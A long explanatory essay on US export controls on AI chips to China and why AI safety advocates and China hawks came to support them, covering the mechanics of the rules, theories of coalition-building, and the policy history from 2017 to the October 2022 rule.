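# Chip export controls on China and the alliance between AI safety advocates and China hawks

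## The controls, the two groups and agreement without shared reasons

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions have survived a change of president, though in altered form, and members of both parties in Congress now want to write parts of them into law. Some supporters of the restrictions fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it, while others fear that China will overtake the United States in technology and military power. These fears have little to do with each other, but for several years the two groups have recommended much the same policy because of them.

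### Why AI depends on a few kinds of chip

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters times the number of words, or fragments of words, in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion fragments, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations. The A100, a leading chip of the same year, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. At the lower rate, training GPT-3 would have taken about 80 years on a single A100, or about a month on a thousand of them working together.

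Newer models take far more. Companies also need chips to run a model after training it, because every answer takes more computation. Ordinary processors suit neither job because they perform only a few operations at a time. AI chips, most of them descended from the graphics processors in gaming computers, perform thousands at once and exchange data quickly with neighbouring chips. The usual word for this processing power is "compute".

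Very few firms can make such chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them but has no chip factories, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the type needed for the most advanced chips. American firms supply much of the other equipment and the design software. Design, manufacture and lithography are all choke points, meaning stages of a supply chain held by so few firms or countries that they can cut others off.

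China has its own chip designers and factories, led by Huawei, but they lag behind. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", which means working to catch up in chip production, where China is very far behind, while competing on applications. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) quotes the president of Tencent, one of the largest Chinese tech companies, telling investors that a new American rule leaves everyone in China with less advanced compute and will probably delay Tencent's next models. Tencent has an interest in blaming Washington for its delays, but an independent researcher in the same article also describes Chinese AI firms as heavily dependent on Nvidia's best chips.

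### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the rules. An export control usually requires the seller to apply for a licence, which the government may grant or refuse, and seldom bans a sale outright. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

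The Bureau classifies chips using a formula it adopted in October 2023. A chip's "total processing performance" is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. A score of 4,800 or more triggers the licence requirement. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, just above the threshold. A chip that scores as little as 1,600 also needs a licence if it packs enough performance into each square millimetre, because otherwise a buyer could assemble the same power from a larger number of small chips.

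The threshold determines only whether a seller needs the government's permission. The government decides separately how readily to grant it, so an administration can loosen the controls considerably without changing the threshold. The Trump administration approved some sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip though not the newest. By November 2026, according to ABC News, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200.

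The regulations sort destination countries into groups. China, including Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as the countries under an American arms embargo. Because a Chinese company can buy chips through a subsidiary abroad or rent time on chips that someone else owns, the rules also depend on where a customer has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips bound for foreign data centres that supply significant amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in the D:5 countries or Macau. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that chips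 will be sent on to other countries, with an exception for sales to American-owned buyers if the seller reports them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

The controls also depend on who will receive the goods. The Entity List is the Bureau's register of foreign companies and people to whom nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. Inspur, a Chinese maker of AI servers, is on it. McGuire (2026) points out that Inspur's American affiliate, Aivres, can still buy AI chips freely because the rules do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, treats this as one of several gaps that Congress and the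 Bureau have yet to close.

The controls would have little effect if they covered only goods made in the United States. The country makes only about a tenth of the world's integrated circuits, according to an essay in Phenomenal World, a magazine of political economy. The Bureau therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends American control to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose a Chinese firm designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. The chip may never enter the United States, but TSMC's factory uses American equipment and software, so the chip is a "direct product" of American technology and TSMC needs a licence to deliver it. TSMC complies because it could not easily run its factories without that equipment. Washington has less power over ASML because the Dutch government has its own licensing system, and American officials have had to combine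 legal pressure with diplomacy.

### Safety advocates and China hawks

AI safety advocates are people and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, either because humans lose control of it or because someone uses it for mass harm. They see chips as a useful point of intervention because, unlike software, which is easy to copy, chips are physical objects that a few factories make and an inspector can count. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring who has large amounts of compute. Many safety advocates come from the philanthropic movement served by the Effective Altruism Forum. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer on the forum for safety-minded readers, calls the 2022 restrictions "arguably the most important compute governance regulations put into effect to date" and warns that its readers hold a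 lot of confused attitudes about them.

Some of the confusion is about whom the controls protect. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a newsletter essay by a supporter of the policy, describes an argument its author hears from American researchers. They argue that everyone wants to avoid an existential catastrophe, the spread of powerful AI makes one more likely, and export controls limit that spread, so everyone should support them, including Chinese researchers. The author agrees about the risk but rejects the conclusion. People may agree that only a few actors should control the most powerful AI and still disagree about which ones. Americans tend to overlook this question because the answer seems obvious in Washington.

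The essay replies to Zilan Qian, who had argued that export controls should not be called AI safety, because the label makes Chinese researchers suspicious of the rest of the safety agenda. Safety advocates thus disagree about whether the policy belongs to their cause, and also about its effects. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user alesziegler wrote that many people of good judgment thought the sale of H200s to China very bad, but that their arguments "just don't make sense". Different institutions also do different work. Some, such as the think tank RAND, work on controls, while others, such as the evaluation group METR and the consultancy Concordia AI, talk to Chinese counterparts. The essay's author hopes that this separation lets both kinds of work succeed.

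China hawks are politicians, officials and analysts who see China as the chief rival of the United States and want to limit its technological and military power. They belong to both parties. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) paired Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, with its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar. The two had jointly urged the government to widen chip controls. Krishnamoorthi cited China's military modernisation, its surveillance of its own people and its persecution of the Uyghurs, but did not mention AI escaping human control.

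The hawks' reasons vary as well. Some think mainly of war over Taiwan, some of human rights, and some want to shelter American industry, a motive that *Export Controls Are AI Safety* assigns to a separate group of protectionists. Wilkins (2026), in *Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?*, writes that nearly every lawmaker, from conservatives to progressives, opposes such sales, and suspects that "national security" is a cover for defending American economic dominance. Wilkins overstates the unanimity, as the next paragraphs will show, but the phrase "national security" does let people with different worries vote together. Few of them can expect the controls to stop Chinese AI altogether, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) judges that chip restrictions alone will not. The more modest aim is to preserve American AI's lead, measured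 in compute or in months.

Many people belong to both camps. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* aims both to reduce existential risk and to hinder authoritarian surveillance. But which worry comes first makes a practical difference, for example in whether Chinese companies should be allowed to rent chips. The paper proposes ending chip sales to these companies but letting them rent computing power from the cloud, with checks for dangerous uses. For someone worried about catastrophe, this has advantages, because the owner of a data centre can monitor customers and cut them off. For a hawk, it defeats the purpose, because a Chinese company can train an equally good model on rented chips. The rule of November 2026 follows the hawks' reasoning.

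### The rival view among those who want to beat China

Export promoters also want the United States to win, but think it should do so by selling chips abroad. They argue that if the world's developers build on American chips, they will depend on American companies, whose profits will pay for the next generation of technology, and that restrictions send those customers to Huawei. The dispute divided both parties. When the Biden administration proposed in January 2025 to limit chip sales to dozens of countries, the two leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, warned against "draconian restrictions", and Semafor quoted Nvidia making a similar case.

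The dispute is also old. The Phenomenal World essay reviews a history of export controls by Mario Daniels and John Krige, who distinguish two doctrines. In the early Cold War, Washington withheld technology from the Soviet Union to preserve America's military lead, even if trade suffered. From the 1980s, under pressure from Japanese competition, officials came to see market share as the foundation of strength, because sales abroad would finance research at home and the armed forces would buy the results. The reviewer thinks this division is too neat and finds both kinds of reasoning in most periods. Both are present today as well: when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rule on rented chips, it said it was committed to the worldwide adoption of American technology and to keeping sensitive technology from misuse.

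People can doubt the controls without wanting to beat China. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the controls only speed up Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. Export promoters make the same argument, but MacCarthy also supports talks with China on AI safety.

The table gives each view in its usual form. Individuals depart from it, most of all in the last column.

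| | Diagnosis | What the controls are for | What would count as success | Acceptable price for lifting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI safety advocates** | Advanced AI may escape control or enable mass harm | Keeping large amounts of compute in few hands; gaining time | Fewer developers able to build dangerous systems, and more caution among those who can | For many, verified limits on AI development that bind both countries |
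| **China hawks** | China will turn AI into military and political power | Slowing Chinese AI | An American lead that lasts | Little that Beijing is likely to offer |
| **Export promoters** | The world may come to run on Chinese technology | Holding back the very best chips, at most | American chips as the world's standard | Market share, or gains in trade talks |

### Two accounts of shared support

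Sociologists who study social movements have terms for the first columns of that table. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, a review of the field, call a movement's account of what is wrong and who is to blame its diagnostic framing, and its account of what to do its prognostic framing. Some of the research they survey suggests that the diagnosis narrows the range of remedies a movement finds reasonable. In one of their examples, activists against nuclear weapons in the 1980s agreed about the danger but disagreed bitterly about its source. Some blamed runaway technology, and others blamed the Soviet Union, the United States or both. Supporters of chip controls have a similar disagreement, but so far they have been able to agree on a remedy.

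Frame bridging is one way that can happen. The term comes from *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986), which used field research among two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood groups to study how organisations bring their outlook into line with that of possible supporters. Bridging is one of the four processes it identified. Benford and Snow define it as linking two or more frames that are "ideologically congruent but structurally unconnected" and that concern the same problem. They cite West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, who tied their cause to those of the peace, ecology, women's and labour movements. Bridging requires someone to explain to each side why the other's concern is also its own. With chips, the explanation might be that a secure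 American lead keeps China in check and also gives developers time to make AI safe.

It is doubtful that the two outlooks agree enough for that. In *Export Control as National Security Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a legal scholar at Yale objects that controls seek safety "not by restricting its harmful use but by restricting its users". A hawk would see nothing wrong with this, since the user is the danger. A safety advocate who thinks that an American company could also lose control of its systems ought to be uneasy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that a concern with the misuse of AI in general turned into a concern with China in particular around 2021 and 2022. If so, one frame absorbed the other, which goes further than bridging the two. But this is a critic's reading, and the shift would look much the same if nobody had changed their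 mind and the hawks had only gained influence.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a different account in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Here, the two groups could agree that Chinese developers should not have the best chips, and give the modest explanation that chips are what those developers lack, without agreeing on why that lack matters.

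People have supported export controls for different reasons before. According to Phenomenal World, congressional records present the 1949 act, the first such law in peacetime, as a response to domestic shortages, foreign policy and national security, roughly in that order, and the Truman administration also valued it as a way to fight inflation. A current example is the Chip Security Act, a bill that Chatham House says would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. Hawks can vote for it to stop smuggling without having to persuade safety advocates, who can support it in the hope that the same technology will one day let governments check compliance with a treaty.

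Scholars of AI policy have recommended such agreements for a different divide, between people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about much more capable future systems. They also describe three weaknesses. Nobody has marked where the agreement ends, so a change in technology or politics can break it without warning. It suits urgent questions better than lasting ones. And by letting people avoid an argument, it may keep them from finding a policy that both sides would have preferred.

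What people say should help distinguish the two accounts. If bridging took place, it changed people's reasons, so safety advocates will have begun to talk about the American lead as good in itself, or hawks about loss of control, and the shared support should be more durable. Under an incompletely theorised agreement, each group keeps its own reasons, so it should sound as it did before and withdraw its support once the policy no longer serves its purpose. Both accounts may be true of different people, which is one reason to follow individuals and organisations through the history as well as the vote counts.

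A third model comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noted in 1983 that two groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they had the Sunday trade to themselves. The model focuses on who profits from a restriction, and it fits the chip controls badly in the most obvious respect, because the largest seller of the restricted product wants to keep selling it. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reports that both chipmakers lobbied the White House to remove or weaken the chip provisions in the annual defence bill.

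American AI developers fit the bootlegger's role better, since the controls deprive their Chinese competitors of compute. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models take business from them. These Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone may download and run them. In July 2026, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter in favour of open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, observes that none of the signatories sells access to a closed model at the frontier. Companies on both sides thus took the position that suited their business, though they may also have believed in it sincerely. Huawei also gains from Nvidia's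 absence from its home market, but it has no say in Washington's policy.

### Three tests

Some safety advocates who welcomed the 2022 rule immediately predicted that the two groups' aims would eventually conflict, because they thought American policymakers wanted to hold back China and had no wish to slow down AI. Later events have tested the agreement at three points.

In 2025 a Republican administration loosened the controls. Hawks in the president's party then had to choose between their view of China and their loyalty to him, and safety advocates found out whether they still had partners on the right. Phenomenal World (2025) recorded two early reactions. Former officials of the first Trump administration joined a letter condemning the change as a strategic mistake, while other hawks assumed the president was seeking concessions from Beijing. That assumption let them support him without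 changing their view of China, as long as they could still expect concessions.

Safety advocates face a harder case when the government applies export-control law to American AI companies. The law covers software and technology as well as hardware, so officials who can decide which chips leave the country are close to being able to decide who may use an American model. Safety advocates have long wanted governments to be able to restrain AI developers, but they may like that power less when it comes without the safety standards they had in mind or is used on the companies they trust most. Hawks would have to weigh control over a dangerous technology against the health of the firms that give the United States its lead.

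The remaining test is a proposal to trade the controls for an agreement with China. The last column of the table suggests that this should divide the groups most sharply, because many safety advocates see the controls as a means and a verified agreement as the better end, while hawks mostly want the restriction itself. Some safety advocates would have offered China an international framework first and restricted chips only if it refused. But someone who has defended the American lead for years may no longer be willing to trade it away. So far governments have seldom forced either group to choose between the controls and an agreement. MacCarthy, writing in November 2026 after the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, expected Washington to tighten the controls and the safety talks with Beijing to go ahead, with neither conditional on the other.

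## 2017 to 2021: how chips became something to restrict

At the start of 2017 the United States had no general policy of keeping AI chips from China. It blocked some sales to supercomputer centres with military ties, but Chinese technology companies could order Nvidia's best products. Over the next four years, two groups came to see the chip supply chain as a place to intervene. Researchers worried that AI could cause a catastrophe were looking for an ingredient of AI that someone could control, while officials worried about China wanted a way to hurt Huawei. Neither group was yet asking for what the government did in October 2022, and the researchers argued against much of it.

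### Leads, races and computing power

Much of the early work on AI catastrophe came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, a small model of an AI race. The model helps explain why people who shared a fear of AI catastrophe could later disagree about China.

In the simplest version of the model, two teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if its rival builds a safe one, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

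Now suppose both teams know that one of them is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the team behind can win only by cutting its own to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level at or below Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of a good outcome is 20%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance rises to 50%.

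The formula supports both cooperation, which lowers *e*, and holding a rival back, which raises Δ. But a rival who resents the restriction may become more hostile, and if *e* grows as fast as Δ, nobody is safer. The model has no variable for which team deserves to win.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) applied similar reasoning to publishing research. Openness spreads the benefits of AI sooner, but it also helps slower teams keep up, which leaves the leader less room to pause for safety. The paper was about what laboratories publish, but ideas are hard to keep secret. If everyone has the algorithms, the hardware to run them on is scarce by comparison.

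Two publications in 2018 drew attention to that hardware. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by 26 authors from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, is mainly about hacking, drones and propaganda. But its list of ideas for further study includes monitoring computing hardware, much as inspectors monitor fissile material and chemical plants. It says a public record of where the world's computing power is located would be useful in itself, and more so if governments later wanted enforceable limits on its use. The passage already outlines compute governance, and it singles out no country. A few months later, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. This made hardware seem like a driver of AI progress as well as something easy to count.

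### A research centre in Washington

These ideas reached American officials largely through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in January 2019. It was set up to study what AI, advanced computing and biotechnology mean for security, and to give policymakers what *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) calls nonpartisan analysis. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave it $55 million over five years. Catastrophic risk is one of the foundation's chief concerns. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services and had earlier studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute. Several of CSET's staff later worked in the Biden White House.

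The Oxford and Georgetown researchers knew one another well. Saif Khan, CSET's chip specialist, co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021), an Oxford survey of the US government's tools for shaping AI, and its acknowledgements thank Matheny and four other people from CSET by name. The acknowledgements are evidence only of acquaintance, and a grant does not prove that the donor chose the conclusions. In its first two years, CSET also made recommendations that would have disappointed a donor who wanted to cut China off from AI chips.

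### Withhold the machines, sell the chips

In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for advice on which emerging technologies to control. Matheny (2019), replying for CSET on 10 January, considered software, chips and chipmaking equipment, and recommended general controls only on the equipment.

Matheny wrote that software is easy to steal and hard to define in law. Because the rules would be vague, honest researchers would share too little for fear of breaking them, and dishonest ones would exploit the vagueness. He made an exception for products prone to abuse by authoritarian states, such as tools for censorship and mass surveillance. Chips also seemed a poor target, because controls could push China to make its own. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer, its builders switched to a Chinese design. Within a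 year and a half the TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world. Intel had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Chinese chip industry had gained about as much, along with experience. Matheny expected controls on AI chips to cause more of this import substitution.

Chipmaking machines looked easier to control. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94% of them. A lithography machine of the newest type cost $120 million and was too large and fragile to smuggle. Export controls on such equipment already existed, and Matheny observed that China had not managed to replace it. But those controls were mild. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that governments usually granted licences for machines a generation or two behind the best. A country that can still buy what it needs has little reason to spend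 billions copying it, so China's record under lenient controls did not show what it would do under strict ones.

Carrick Flynn had come to CSET from the Oxford institute. His February 2020 paper kept Matheny's conclusions but made the one on chips depend on restricting chipmaking machines first. AI chips, he wrote, were "not yet a promising target". He argued that if Washington restricted chips while China could still buy the machines, China would build factories and make its own. If Washington restricted the machines first, China would have to keep importing chips, and the exporting countries could then refuse particular buyers and uses.

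Two months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) worked this out in more detail. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop licensing exports to China of lithography machines able to print transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller. (The best factories were then reaching 5.) Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% if advanced production was weighted more heavily. They also recommended that democracies keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial purposes. These sales were part of how the plan would work, not a concession to industry, because a Chinese company that can buy a better chip from abroad has no reason to keep a struggling domestic factory in business.

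That July the two repeated the order of steps in public. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Limit China's Access to Semiconductor Equipment Through Stricter Export Controls* (2020), they wanted controls on equipment first and, if those worked, limits that would let chips into China only for civilian use. They also warned that the plan depended on allies. If the United States acted alone, China could buy from other countries. A summary of the proposal, CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, lists the Netherlands and Japan as the allies needed for the equipment controls and South Korea and Taiwan as those needed for the chip controls. It says Taiwan might be reluctant.

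*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) turned the plan into a set of options with a decision tree. Officials would normally refuse licences for the most advanced lithography machines, along with certain materials and the software that Chinese factories need. As a fallback, they could restrict chip-design software. They would consider restricting chips only after that, and mainly for the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and uses such as nuclear weapons design or surveillance. Khan, an early supporter of the controls, also raised two ideas that were disputed later. He listed control of access to cloud computing as an option, years before the government wrote rules for rented chips, and he suggested offering looser export controls in trade talks in return for an end to Chinese subsidies.

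Ben Buchanan, also at CSET, made the general argument for paying attention to hardware. He described AI as a "triad" of data, algorithms and computing power. In CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he complained that policymakers focused mostly on the first two. Data got the most attention at the time because people thought China's huge population and weak privacy laws would give it an advantage. If computing power mattered as much, the advantage lay with the countries that controlled the chip supply chain.

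Matheny justified his advice by warning that the security of the United States and the world would suffer if democracies lost their lead in AI. Flynn gave the same reason in almost the same words, and Khan and Flynn wrote about advanced weapons and surveillance. None of these three texts mentions AI escaping human control. Perhaps Matheny, Khan and Flynn were putting a worry about catastrophe into terms the Commerce Department would accept. But they may equally have meant what they wrote, since a person can fear both runaway AI and a surveillance state. Either way, an official reading CSET's papers in 2020 would have found nothing in them to distinguish their writers from moderate China hawks.

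### From Huawei to the chip factories

The China hawks' path to chip controls began in July 2017, when China's State Council published a New Generation AI Development Plan that set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That December, the Trump administration's National Security Strategy named China a strategic competitor. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reports that American newspapers were full of talk about an AI arms race by the summer of 2018, and traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a Wired article that October.

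Officials were at least as worried about another Chinese policy, "military-civil fusion", a programme for sharing technology between private companies and the armed forces. *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (2020), a report on chipmaking equipment, treats it as part of a plan to dominate advanced manufacturing and drive out foreign competitors. If every Chinese company might pass technology to the armed forces, a sale to any of them was suspect.

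The administration's first big target was Huawei, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Huawei was the leading supplier of equipment for 5G mobile networks, which American officials feared it could use for spying. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. In *The Missing Chips*, Bown (2021) describes this as an attempt to cut off Huawei's inputs, especially semiconductors. He calls it an unusual choice, because Washington might have been expected to use financial sanctions, and a clumsy one, because so much of the supply chain lies abroad. Huawei designed its own chips and had TSMC make them in Taiwan, where the new restriction hardly applied.

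The department took a year to close that gap. In May 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed and a foreign factory had made with American equipment, and in August to nearly any chip for Huawei that relied on American technology. TSMC stopped supplying the company in September. Officials had discovered what CSET was also writing about, that whoever controls the machines has power over the chips. Khan and Flynn wanted to withhold machines so that China would keep buying chips, but the Huawei rule used the machines as a legal basis for withholding the chips themselves.

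The next target, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), was closer to CSET's. SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker, and Khan and Flynn had calculated that state subsidies came to more than 40% of its revenue. American officials had already pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping its most advanced lithography machine to China, and the Dutch had let the export licence lapse. In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List, citing its ties to the Chinese military. The department would presume against licensing exports to SMIC of anything "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. This rule was much narrower than the 45-nanometre threshold Khan and Flynn had proposed, and the word "uniquely" exempted the many machines that can make both older and newer chips.

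The administration also did not share CSET's doubts about controlling software. In January 2020 it began to require licences for exports of AI software that analyses satellite images, the first control of its kind (Bown 2020). The software was narrow and had obvious military uses, so Matheny and Flynn might not have objected much. But the control suggests that the government was trying one technology after another without a theory of which ingredient mattered most.

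The measures against Huawei and SMIC each applied to a named company. Kot (2025) examines why policy then moved towards whole countries in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis. Since the 1990s Washington had generally approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly help the Chinese military. Kot argues that this works only if officials can tell the two apart, and that Xi Jinping's efforts to join the civilian and military economies made American officials give up trying. The thesis studies a single case, as Kot acknowledges. American fear of China may have grown for other reasons and led officials to see every Chinese firm as military. But if Kot's argument is even partly right, CSET's plan had a weakness. Its second step was to sell chips for peaceful uses and refuse them for dangerous ones, which depended on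 a distinction that the hawks no longer believed in.

The two camps were already reading each other's work. *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage*, from the advocacy group China Tech Threat, presents Khan to the group's followers as a leading expert whose reports show the importance of export controls. In the same piece Khan asks for controls that are "crafted in a targeted way" and do little collateral damage, but the group could use his expertise without adopting that restraint.

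### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was where both groups could endorse the same recommendation. Congress created it in 2018, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was a member. Abdelhady, a lawyer who advises on export rules, noted in January 2020 that the commission had already recommended controls to protect American and allied advantages in hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment". The recommendation came after Matheny's letter to the Commerce Department and before Flynn's paper.

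Safety organisations also tried to influence the commission. In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, sent it a joint submission, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*, to inform its final report.

That report appeared in March 2021. It warned that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans" and called for far more military spending on AI. Its chip proposals closely followed the CSET pattern. It recommended that the United States aim to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China advanced lithography machines. For the chips themselves, the commission proposed only that exporters certify and report that buyers would not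 use them to violate human rights, so the most hawkish official document on AI at the time still envisaged Chinese companies buying American AI chips. The commission also recommended talks with China and Russia about AI and the stability of nuclear deterrence.

### Who promoted the story of a race

By then most people in Washington assumed that the two countries were racing. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) argues that American technology companies did much to spread this belief because it served their interests. Yi-Ling Liu made the argument for a general audience in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Her article cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build AI as capable as a human, and that OpenAI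 needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned him after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the Pentagon, invoked China when they asked for a larger military budget for AI, and both won large contracts.

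The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, had made a similar observation in 2019, identifying the industry and the defence establishment as the loudest promoters of the arms-race story. A review by He and Heeks found the same criticism throughout the scholarly literature, though some of the scholars they reviewed think the promoters believed what they said. The strongest claim comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes as saying that the story that China is racing towards superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

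There is good evidence of self-interest, but it only partly explains the chip controls. In the examples from before 2022, the companies wanted lighter regulation, government contracts or public money. None of them was asking Washington to restrict chips, which would have shut their suppliers and some of their own partners out of a large market. The race story helps to explain why officials felt they had to act on Chinese AI, but the CSET papers and the experience with Huawei probably better explain why they chose hardware. China did have a plan, dating from 2017, to lead the world in AI, though that goal was far from a race to superintelligence.

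Liu discloses that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also supports the centre that employs her as a resident journalist. The funding does not seem to have softened the article, which names the foundation among the forces behind Biden's chip policy. But the article is not an independent check on the paper, because Liu wrote both and Hashim edits Transformer.

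### What safety advocates said about racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh's view had hardly changed in eight years. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, his 2018 paper with Stephen Cave, warned that even talking about a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. That was close to the common opinion among safety advocates at the time. Under the Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 with the support of many leading AI researchers, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead, and neither document makes an exception for China.

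Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, held the same view. In 2017 he warned that a technological race between the United States and China would create ideal conditions for a safety disaster. That same year, if the New Yorker's account is right, Altman, then OpenAI's co-chair, was using the prospect of that race to ask for money. Amodei later founded Anthropic and became a leading supporter of chip controls.

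Safety researchers who wrote for Washington already sounded a little different. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019), written for a national security magazine by three researchers associated with the Oxford institute, began with America's need to maintain its technological advantage. Matheny and Flynn worried about democracies losing their lead. In terms of the 2013 model, these researchers were talking about Δ, while another part of the movement was talking about enmity. The two groups had little friction yet, perhaps because the proposals would have left Chinese laboratories free to buy the same chips as everyone else.

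## October 2022: the rule and the dispute over who shaped it

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that went further than either CSET or the National Security Commission had advised. It ended nearly all sales of the best AI chips to China, to civilian as well as military buyers, and tried to stop China from making such chips itself. Several officials who had worked on the rule came from CSET. Critics soon attributed the policy to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. The critics were right about where the officials had worked, but it is harder to show how that affected the rule.

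### Four targets

The rule first targeted finished chips. A seller needed a licence for any chip that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. A fast gaming chip met only the first, because it works inside a single computer and does not need fast links to thousands of other chips. The Bureau would deny licences by default, so the requirement amounted to a ban, even for American companies with data centres in China. The foreign direct product rule extended the ban to chips from designers anywhere in the world.

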